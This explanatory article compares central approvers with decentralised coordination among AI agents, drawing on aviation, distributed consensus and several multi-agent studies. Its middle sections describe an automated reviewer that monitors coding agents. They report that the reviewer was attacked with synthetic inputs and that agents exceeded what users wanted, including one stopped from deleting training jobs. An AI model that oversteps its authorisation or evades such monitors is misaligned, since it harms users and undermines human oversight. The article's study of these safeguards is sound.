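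The model doesn't cover hard limits. It penalizes a mismatch between d₁ and d₂ but doesn't forbid it, and the penalty for a small mismatch is small. With a compute budget or a file lock, even a small mismatch may be a violation. The result supports letting agents coordinate by talking when they choose compatible formats or divide up work, but it doesn't show that talking can replace a quota. The model also assumes that agents act sensibly on the messages they exchange, whereas the GPT-5.2 agents in DPBench often didn't do what they had announced.

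### Dividing the centre's calculation among the agents

Some procedures need a centre because of the calculations involved. In the earlier example, a coding agent and a testing agent share 100 units. The coding agent gets a payoff of 80x − x²/2 from x units, and the testing agent gets 60y − y²/2 from y units. The best split gives the coding agent 60 units and the testing agent 40, with a shadow price of 20. If the charge actually reduces the coding agent's payoff, that agent can gain by reporting that each unit is worth 20 less to it than it really is. The price then falls to 10 and the coding agent gets only 50 units, but its payoff after the charge rises from 1,800 to 2,250.

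The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism removes this incentive by charging each agent for the loss it causes the others. Without the coding agent, the testing agent would use 60 units and get 1,800. With the coding agent present, the testing agent uses 40 and gets 1,600, so the coding agent pays 200 of the 3,000 it gets from its own units and keeps 2,800. If the coding agent overstates the value of each unit by 20, it gets 70 units, but its charge rises to 450 and it keeps only 2,700. It also gains nothing by understating the value.

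Somebody has to collect the reports, find the best allocation for the whole group, and find it again with each agent left out in turn. An agent that calculated its own charge could set it to zero, so the mechanism normally has a trusted centre do this work.

David Parkes and Jeffrey Shneidman showed in 2004 how to give much of this work to the agents. The coding agent keeps the best total for the group minus what the testing agent would get alone, or 4,600 − 1,800 = 2,800. It gains when the group's total rises, so it has an incentive to help find the best allocation. It would also gain by understating what the testing agent would get alone, so other agents must calculate that number. Where these incentives aren't enough, several agents do the same calculation, and a penalty applies if their answers differ. Each agent then does best by following the procedure if the others do too.

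One weakness is that the testing agent gains nothing from calculating the 1,800 carefully, because it doesn't receive the charge. Another is that agents could collude to lower one another's charges. Somebody also has to collect the charges and carry out the allocation, though this takes far less knowledge and computing power than working it out.

### When nobody knows the agent's bias

Delegation theory usually treats the agent's bias, b, as a known constant, but an AI agent's bias may change with its instructions, a model update or, as with Borah's kings, its role.

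The next table shows the server example when the cap doesn't match the bias. An uninformed centre would lose 0.083 in every row.

| Agent's bias | No cap | Cap at 0.9 | Cap at 0.7 | Cap at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.046 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.069 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.142 | 0.101 | 0.083 |

A cap that is too loose can do much more harm than one that is too tight. Suppose a rule-setter observes a bias of 0.1 for months and sets the cap at 0.9, which is ideal for that bias. If an update then raises the bias to 0.5, the average loss rises from 0.009 to 0.142. With a cap of 0.7, the loss would have risen from 0.015 to 0.101.

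A cap of 0.5 is never worse than letting the uninformed centre decide, however large the agent's upward bias. The centre would choose 0.5. Under the cap, the agent chooses either 0.5 or less, and because it never aims below the right amount, any lower choice is closer to the right amount than 0.5 is. A rule-setter who knows only that an agent tends to use too much can therefore let it use less than the default without asking and require permission for more.

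This guarantee fails if the bias might go either way. The cap would not stop an agent that tests too little from skipping most of its tests. A floor at 0.5 would prevent this, but together with the cap it would leave the agent no choice. So a rule-setter needs to know at least the direction of the bias. For spending or computing time, the main worry is usually overuse, but it is harder to say which way an agent might err when it decides how to reorganise a database.

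### How well people approve agents' requests

Approval is useful against an unknown bias only if the approver notices bad proposals. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 per cent of the coding agent's permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent. Most prompts concern routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected a much larger share of the plans that Claude submitted for approval, 39 per cent.

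To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

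Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. People refused only 6 of the commands that the model allowed, so adding human review to the automatic check would have made almost no difference in this test.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a destroyed file would not have mattered to them, and people may be more careful with their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous.

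Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and because a model graded the harm.

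In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the automatic reviewer missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

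If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a person catches 13.6 per cent of those, they must review about 7,400 prompts to stop one dangerous command. At ten seconds per prompt, that takes about 20 hours. In long sessions, where people catch only 5 per cent, it takes about 56 hours. Few people would knowingly accept this arrangement, and many Claude Code users have already abandoned it. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python, which can do almost anything, so they delegate with hardly any limits.

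People rejected 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that their attention is better spent reviewing plans than approving individual commands. The rate doesn't measure how well they detect danger, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A person who reviews one plan and sets limits for carrying it out makes far fewer decisions than one who approves every command.

### The case for each design today

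Anthropic's evidence is also the best current argument for a central approver, provided that the approver is a program. A program doesn't tire, and its owner can improve it for every agent at once. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's reviewer with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer stopped an agent inside the company from deleting training jobs and shutting down processes on about 2,000 groups of containers.

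The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which are cheap talk, so the agent can't argue it into agreeing. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the reviewer worse at spotting actions that went too far. With several agents, the reviewer also has to check work when one agent hands it to another. A subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction as if it came from the user, so a task the user never wanted can look fully authorised from the subagent's side.

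Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues make the most developed argument on the other side in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. They want to build systems from agents with deliberately narrow abilities and permissions. For instance, no single agent in a company should be able to read private data, read untrusted web pages and also send messages outside, because an attacker could use it to steal the data. If each ability belongs to a separate agent, and the channels between the agents carry only certain kinds of message, the system blocks the attack without judging individual actions. The approach also makes faults easier to trace to one component.

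Hyland and colleagues present a position paper without experiments, and they raise the main objections themselves. Narrow agents can produce unexpected behaviour together, some tasks need broad abilities, and an orchestrator with access to everything would bring back the concentrated power that the design is meant to avoid. They still recommend approval for risky tasks, with the agent that proposes an action kept separate from whoever approves it.

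Others prefer decentralisation because the parties have no centre they all trust. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, Singh, Lu and colleagues give the example of hospitals and research laboratories that hold useful data but can't hand it to a central organisation. They want such groups to find each other and cooperate under common protocols, much as anyone can start a website by following the Internet's standards. They acknowledge that privacy makes cheats and free riders harder to detect, and that computing on encrypted data from many sources is still impractical. As a safeguard, they propose a network of well-equipped "super-nodes" that enforce the rules, which would give some participants more power than others.

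One of the co-authors, Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab, doubts this vision will prevail. He told MIT Sloan he thinks "nine out of 10 paths" lead to agents consolidated under corporate control.

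## Single points of failure, with and without an approver

A central approver helps only if it is running, keeps up with requests and decides correctly. It is a single point of failure, meaning that its failure alone can stop or corrupt the whole system. But if nobody approves actions, a single agent's mistake may break a shared constraint.

### When the approver stops, falls behind or errs

When the approver stops working, a system fails closed if it blocks new requests until the approver returns, as Claude Code's auto mode does. It fails open if it lets them through.

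Suppose the agents propose 1,000 actions an hour, one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the approver catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but is down for one hour in every 100. Over 100 hours, the agents propose 100 dangerous actions. If the system fails closed, about 10 of these get through and 1,000 actions have to wait. If it fails open, about 11 get through and nothing waits. Failing open lets through only about one more dangerous action here because the outages are unrelated to the dangerous actions. An attacker who can crash the approver can time dangerous actions to coincide with an outage, when a system that fails open lets them all through.

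The rule-setter can also set up a compromise in advance. With a budget of 100 compute units, the approver could hand out 80, and each of four agents could keep 5 in reserve for an outage. Small jobs would continue, and the total would stay within the limit. Blocking everything isn't always safe, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

An approver that makes 600 decisions an hour and receives 1,000 requests falls behind by 400 every hour. After three hours, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one takes two hours to reach the front. By then the proposal may no longer fit the codebase.

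Waiting times grow even before the approver reaches its capacity. In the standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and decisions vary in length, the average time from request to answer is

1/(600 − r) hours

for r requests an hour. That is 12 seconds at 300 requests, one minute at 540 and ten minutes at 594. If the rule-setter lets agents take half of the 1,000 actions without asking, the average falls to 36 seconds. A second approver would also help, but the two would need a shared record, or each might approve a job that fits the budget only without the other's. Cursor dealt with a similar bottleneck by removing the agent that integrated its coding agents' work.

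An approver's wrong decisions are harder to notice than outages or backlogs, because a wrong approval looks the same as a right one. An approver that misreads the shared limit as 1,000 units will repeat the mistake for every agent. Separate limits in the agents' own software can catch some of these errors, but an agent may then get conflicting orders from the approver and its own software.

### The Überlingen collision

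On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided at about 35,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without the controller. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS computers tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

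According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, the controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The visual alert for impending conflicts was off because of technical work that night, and his screen did not show this. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres were also off, and a fault in the backup system kept him from phoning Friedrichshafen airport, where a delayed Airbus was about to land. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call him but could not get through.

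The last minute went as follows:

1. About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend.
2. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend and continued, although the copilot pointed out that TCAS said "climb".
3. The controller, who didn't know about the TCAS advisories, repeated his order.
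4. The Boeing's crew reported its descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller missed the message, which overlapped with a call from the Airbus.

The BFU concluded that the controller's order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The two TCAS advisories were also consistent with each other. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

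The rules at the time were unclear about whether TCAS or the controller had priority. The Tupolev's operations manual favoured the controller, the manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, and international rules allowed for the pilot's judgement. Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even against a controller's order. This makes sense because TCAS coordinates both aircraft, while the controller could not have seen the Boeing descending until his screen updated 20 seconds before the collision.

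UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a British aviation rule, now requires pilots to do this. Under the rule, the controller's duty to separate the affected aircraft ends when a pilot reports an advisory or leaves the cleared path to follow one. It resumes once the controller acknowledges that the aircraft has returned to its clearance or is returning under a new one. Guidance from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives TCAS lower priority than warnings about stalling, wind shear and the ground.

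AI agents that have both an approver and safeguards of their own need a similar rule. If doing nothing is safe, the approver and the agents' safeguards can each have the power to stop an action. If somebody has to act, the power to stop actions isn't enough. Suppose the testing agent and the data agent overload a server, and one of them has to move to a smaller one. The approver tells the testing agent to move, but under the agents' own protocol, the data agent should move and the testing agent should stay. If the testing agent follows the approver and the data agent follows the protocol, both move and overload the smaller server.

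### What removing the approver does to the odds

Suppose that each of ten agents has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day and that their failures are independent. If any one of them can do a job, the job fails only if all ten fail. The chance of this is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. But if any one of them can break a constraint, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096,

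or 9.6 per cent.

Decentralisation therefore makes work more likely to continue but limits less likely to hold. An approver does the opposite. For example, it might catch nine violations in ten but be down on 1 per cent of days, when the system fails closed and blocks every action that needs approval.

| | No approver | With an approver |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agent breaks the constraint | 9.6% | about 1.0% |
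| No agent can work | practically 0% | 1% |

The rule-setter can also lower the 9.6 per cent without an approver. If only two of the ten agents have permission to do anything that could break the constraint, the figure falls to 2.0 per cent. Another way is to set quotas that leave room for one violator. The limit then fails only if two or more agents break the rules on the same day, which has a chance of

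1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.0043.

At 0.43 per cent, this is lower than with the approver, provided that software caps what any one agent can take.

### Faulty agents in flat and hierarchical teams

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found that hierarchy helped teams withstand a faulty agent. They put one in each of six teams, either by rewriting an agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The teams used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o for programming, arithmetic, translation and judging texts. Average performance fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, 10.5 per cent in flat teams, where agents talk to each other as equals, and 23.7 per cent in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next.

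In the hierarchical teams, however, the faulty agent was always a debater or a problem-solver, never the judge or critic who produced the final result. The experiment therefore shows that a sound supervisor can filter out a worker's mistakes. It doesn't show what happens when the supervisor is faulty. The teams also differed in size. One of the two flat systems had only two agents, so one faulty agent made up half the team, while the hierarchical teams had three or four agents.

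Huang and colleagues helped the more vulnerable teams by instructing agents to challenge what they received and adding an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. Together, these changes recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the performance lost to the faulty agent. The inspector resembles an approver that corrects work instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced failures in four kinds of centralised system, used for research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval. The orchestrator, the agent at the top, caused a substantial majority of the failures, while workers caused only 32.4 per cent. This doesn't prove that the teams would do better without an orchestrator, since they would still have to make the difficult planning decisions.

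Zhu and colleagues also found that models with strong reasoning often failed as orchestrators despite doing well on isolated tasks. They attribute this to the message history, which takes up more and more of the orchestrator's context. In their mathematical model, this history adds uncertainty about which worker to choose next, and the added uncertainty grows with the logarithm of time. So even without a queue of requests, an orchestrator can become overloaded and make worse decisions as the task goes on.

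*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking result against hierarchy. The study disrupted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs of web tasks, software engineering and office work. In the sequential team, a worker passed its evidence to a verifier, which passed it to a final decision-maker. The flat team did the same, except that the worker also sent its evidence directly to the decision-maker. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor assigned the work, checked the evidence and made the decision. With disrupted messages, the flat team succeeded in 53.0 per cent of runs, the sequential team in 3.3 per cent and the hierarchical team in 3.2 per cent.

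Most of this advantage came from the extra path. When the worker's final message got lost, the flat team's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than either other team's. When an earlier message got lost, the difference was less than one point. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the final message, so the choice of faults favoured the flat team. A supervisor that received the evidence by two routes might have done as well.

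In both experiments, the teams that coped best gave the final decision-maker more than one version of the information. In the earlier one, for example, the judge saw several answers to the same question. Having a second source may matter more than whether the team has a boss.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often failures went unnoticed when they began. Among failed runs with complete records, this happened in 76.2 per cent of those with an incomplete message and in none of those with a missing final message. In one case, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required the evidence. Software that checks for required fields could catch such gaps, but it wouldn't catch a complete message with false contents.

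### Common-mode failure

The calculations so far assumed that agents fail independently. In a common-mode failure, one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together. The technical work in Zurich, for example, disabled both the visual alert and the direct telephone lines. In the AWS outage, three copies of a program protected the service against a crash but not against the flaw that all three shared.

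AI agents can share a cause of failure in the same way. Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for agents built on similar models that are vulnerable to the same inputs. They also describe conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. Even agents with different weaknesses can then make the same mistake.

Suppose ten copies of a model each have a 1 per cent chance of failure and always succeed or fail together. The chance that at least one breaks the constraint is 1 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent if they failed independently, but any failure involves all ten. Quotas that leave room for one violator therefore no longer help much, and fail 1 per cent of the time instead of the 0.43 per cent expected with independent failures. Shared mistakes also weaken checking, because two reviewers that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous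 actions would both miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but 10 per cent if their mistakes were identical.

Different models fall somewhere between these extremes. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models gave wrong answers to the same 160 of more than 12,000 exam questions. On one question, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42.3 per cent of the time on one dataset, compared with 12.7 per cent by chance, and 60 per cent of the time on another. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so choosing the best available model for both an agent and its reviewer may make the review less independent.

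These percentages count only cases in which both models were already wrong, so they are not the chance that a reviewer misses an agent's mistake. Some questions also have a wrong answer that many models give. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often two models share a wrong answer with how often one would expect them to, given how often other models choose it. A shared mistake is equally harmful to someone relying on the reviewer whatever its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Switching to another model may help if the two models share an unusual weakness, but not if nearly every model gets the question wrong.

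Using different models also doesn't help against a flawed constraint. Suppose the rule-setter wants to give four agents 25 units each but types 40. If every agent uses its full quota, the total reaches 160, even though no agent has broken a rule. An approver that reads the same quota file would approve every job. The rule-setter is a single point of failure even in a system with no approver. A monitor that compares the cloud provider's actual bill with a separately written budget could detect the error, because it relies on neither the quota file nor the agents' reports.

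### Running several copies of the approver

A company can keep a central approver without depending on one machine by running several copies that vote. It needs 2f + 1 copies to keep working correctly if up to f of them crash. If up to f copies may behave arbitrarily (Byzantine faults), it needs 3f + 1.

The company needs three copies so that if one crashes, the other two can still make decisions, each of which requires two votes. Suppose the agents have used 60 of 100 units, and the testing agent and the data agent each ask for 30. Copies A and B approve the testing agent's job and record that only 10 units remain. The data agent also needs two votes, and at least one has to come from A or B, so its request fails.

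Three copies aren't enough if one of them behaves arbitrarily. A and B could approve the testing agent's job, and B could then hide this from C and approve the data agent's job with it, which brings the total to 120. Requiring all three votes would prevent this, but then a single silent copy could block everything. With four copies and three votes per decision, any two groups of three share at least two copies. At most one of these is faulty, so the other will refuse the second job. In general, two groups of 2f + 1 out of 3f + 1 copies share at least

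2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

copies, which is one more than the number of faulty ones.

These numbers apply when messages may take arbitrarily long, so nobody can tell a slow copy from a failed one. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport showed in 1980 that even with reliable timing, 3f + 1 copies are necessary if a copy can't prove what another one told it. Digital signatures can reduce the number, but only if messages arrive within a known time.

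Suppose each copy is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A single approver would then be unavailable for about 88 hours a year. Three copies that need two votes would be unavailable for 2.6 hours, and four copies that need three votes for 5.2 hours. Protection against arbitrary faults therefore requires a fourth copy and makes the system somewhat less available than it would be with three. The copies also have to exchange messages. If each sends its vote to all the others, three copies send 6 messages per round, four send 12 and seven send 42.

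Replication doesn't relieve an overloaded approver. In the usual design, every copy processes every request, so four copies that can each handle 600 requests an hour together still handle only 600.

Replication also does not protect against mistakes that the copies share. Suppose four reviewers each wrongly approve 10 per cent of dangerous actions, and an action needs three approvals. Only 0.37 per cent of dangerous actions would get through if the reviewers' mistakes were independent, but 10 per cent would if all four ran the same model and made the same mistakes. Language models can also disagree even when none is faulty, which could leave a harmless request without enough votes. A simple program, such as the meter that reserves compute units, is therefore easier to replicate than a model that judges whether an action is wise.

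### Can language-model agents reach agreement?

Agents might also do without an approver by agreeing on each decision among themselves. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested a very simple version of this. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer one number over another. In each round, the agents proposed a number, explained their choice to everyone and voted on whether to stop. They succeeded if at least two thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest agents had settled on the same number, which one of them had started with.

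Even without any faulty agents, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8 per cent. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6 per cent of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3 per cent. Merely warning the agents that some of the others might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

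Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to groups of eight honest ones. Even one made success collapse, although it couldn't block the vote alone, since only six of the nine agents had to vote to stop. The malicious agents had to send everyone the same message. Real attackers might do more damage by sending different messages to different agents, the same trick that makes three copies of an approver insufficient.

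Both models were small and from the same family, so larger ones may do better. But when no agent is faulty, ordinary software can solve the problem in one round, for instance by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. Agents that need to agree on a budget or a lock can leave the voting to such a program and use the language model only to decide what to propose.

Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, either. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) therefore measures the accuracy of strong and weak agents separately, before and after six rounds of discussion, to see whether the weak agents learn from the strong ones or mislead them.

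In the number game, most failed groups ran out of time, and few settled on an invalid number. If the agents had been deciding whether to start a job, they would have behaved like a system that fails closed, staying within the limit but getting nothing done.

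## What teams of language-model agents have shown

Sharing forks, as in DPBench, and agreeing on a number are small puzzles. Researchers and developers have also given teams of language-model agents longer tasks, such as analysing company filings, writing a compiler and building a web browser. Only some of these teams had an agent in charge.

### Five team designs on six kinds of task

Researchers at Google and MIT made the broadest comparison. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five designs:

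- A single agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents each attempt the task without communicating, and an aggregator strings their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the task, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also exchange some messages directly.

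They ran all 45 combinations on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They ran only 40 on two more benchmarks, because Anthropic withdrew one of the models before they could test it on those. This made 260 configurations in total. All the designs had the same prompts, tools and computing budget.

The table gives a single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a team did the work instead. For example, +80.8% in finance means the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

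| Kind of task | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, centralised teams did 19.2 per cent worse than a single agent, and independent agents did 1.7 per cent better.

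The kind of task mattered much more than whether the team had an orchestrator. In the table, the success rates of centralised and decentralised teams differ by at most about five percentage points. But centralised teams scored 28 points higher than a single agent in finance and 29 points lower in planning.

Judging from the agents' logs, the likely reason is that the finance work could be divided among agents, while the planning tasks consisted of steps that depended on one another. In finance, one agent could follow news about regulation while a second went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In the planning tasks, which were set in the game Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third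 do the crafting, and it used up much of its budget on messages between them.

In the study's "decentralised" design, the agents debate one answer until they agree. None of the five designs tests agents that each act on their own within shared limits, as the four agents with the compute budget do. The study therefore shows when extra agents help with a task, but not whether agents need an approver to stay within a limit.

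The equal budgets also seem to have been upper limits, which some designs came closer to using up than others. Single agents and centralised teams had almost the same average success rate (46.6 and 46.3 per cent), but single agents achieved three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used fewer tokens. The models are old by now (the newest is from 2025), and the software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per configuration.

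### What an error amplification of 17.2 means

The study also used the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate "error amplification", meaning how much extra work arose from failures of coordination. The estimates were 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. People often quote the first and last of these, and it is easy to misread 17.2 as meaning that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

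Kim and colleagues also define a task-level figure, which is simply

share of tasks the team fails ÷ share of tasks a single agent fails.

They put it at about 1.1 to 1.3, and their average success rates give a similar result. Independent agents failed 63.0 per cent of tasks and single agents failed 53.4 per cent, a ratio of 1.18. The ratio of centralised teams' failure rate to that of single agents is 1.01.

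The larger numbers are also hard to interpret. Independent agents have the highest amplification, but they don't coordinate, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures for them when classifying errors. Once the researchers controlled for other measures of coordination, amplification did not significantly predict how well a team performed.

The classification gives better evidence that checking helps. The rate of overlooking something established earlier was 24.1 per cent for independent agents, 11.2 per cent for decentralised teams and 8.3 per cent for centralised ones. Most of the improvement came with debate, and an orchestrator added a little more.

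### How far the results can predict

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, a single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. It explained about 37 per cent of the variation among configurations not used for fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A formula using only the model's ability and the number of tools and agents explained 36 per cent, so the measures of coordination added very little.

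The full formula picked the best design for 87 per cent of these configurations. But the configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and the formula predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark it had no data from.

The study's best-known rule of thumb is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. On office tasks, however, decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time. The statistical support for the rule is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. Their strictest checks support the finding that teams do better on tasks where a single agent does better, but not the term in the formula that represents shrinking gains from extra agents.

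Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also found little difference between designs. Their five designs used the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template to forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets, where people bet on future events. No two designs differed by a statistically significant amount after they corrected for the number of comparisons, though 100 markets may be too few to detect a moderate difference. They warn that in most comparisons the larger team also has more tool calls or longer transcripts, so it may do better because it has more information rather than because it coordinates well.

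### A compiler built without an orchestrator

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions for a processor. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The compiler has 100,000 lines, cost just under $20,000 and can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

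The team had no orchestrator. The agents also ran without permission prompts, inside containers that limited what they could damage. Each chose its own next task, usually the most obvious one, and claimed it as follows:

1. The agent adds a text file named after the task, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder.
2. If another agent tries to claim the same task, git, the software that keeps track of changes to the code, forces it to pick a different one.
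3. The agent works in its own copy of the code, merges the other agents' changes into it, uploads the result and removes the claim.

Tests served as the shared constraint. An agent could see which tests failed, pick one and work on the compiler until it passed. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because agents that rely on a faulty test solve the wrong problem. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to prevent this. The checks were close to being an approver for finished work, but the agents still didn't need permission for individual steps.

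This worked well while hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons. Once 99 per cent of the tests passed, each agent moved on to a different open-source program that the compiler could not yet build. The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because it was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

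Carlini restored progress by using GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to be in the new compiler's share, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. Suppose the kernel has 1,000 files and ten of them each trigger a different bug. An agent that compiles 100 random files with the new compiler will hit one of those bugs on average, and different agents will tend to hit different ones.

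The split was imperfect because some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Coupled constraints cause the same difficulty. Testing one file at a time could not find these pairs, so the agents needed another method.

### Twenty equal agents and one lock file

Cursor's attempt to have agents build a web browser began much less successfully. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a first multi-agent design in which agents of equal status used one shared file to see what the others were doing and choose their own tasks. Agents had to lock the file before changing it, but they held the lock too long, failed to release it or tried to take it when they already had it. According to Lin's earlier account, some changed the file without locking it at all. Twenty agents got no more done than one to three would have.

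A short calculation shows how a lock can do this. If each agent holds the lock for a fraction h of its working time, and only one can hold it at once, the team can do at most the work of

1/h agents.

If each agent needs the lock for one second in every ten minutes, 600 agents could share it before it slowed them down. If agents hold the lock for between a third and all of their working time, the formula gives a throughput of one to three agents.

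Cursor then removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, but an agent's change failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the waiting but not the confusion. The agents also still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so no agent took responsibility for the browser as a whole.

Planning helped, though the design took several attempts. In the first, a planner wrote a plan, an executor assigned the pieces to workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. The slowest worker held up everyone else. In the next, the executor also planned, and it had so many jobs that it would stop for no reason, do the workers' tasks itself or declare the project finished too early. In the final design, planners only plan, and they can assign part of their area to subplanners. Workers each use their own copy of the code, don't communicate with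 one another and send the planner a report when they finish. This system ran for a week without human intervention and reached about 1,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) per hour.

For a time, Cursor also had an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all the work and merged it. It soon became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers depended on it, so Cursor removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves. At 1,000 commits per hour, an integrator that handled one commit at a time would have had 3.6 seconds for each.

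Requiring every commit to be free of errors had a similar effect. One typo could halt the system, and many agents then rushed to fix it and got in each other's way, much as the compiler agents did with the kernel. Cursor decided to accept a small, steady number of errors. Lin suggests that an agent could regularly take a snapshot of the code and clean it up before release. Tolerating errors suits an experimental browser, where an error does little harm before someone repairs it.

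### Why the two lock files worked so differently

Both accounts come from the projects' developers, and both projects showcase their companies' products. Neither project had a control group, and they differed in models, goals and number of agents. Cursor also changed several things at once when it introduced planners. Comparing the projects can therefore suggest explanations but can't confirm them.

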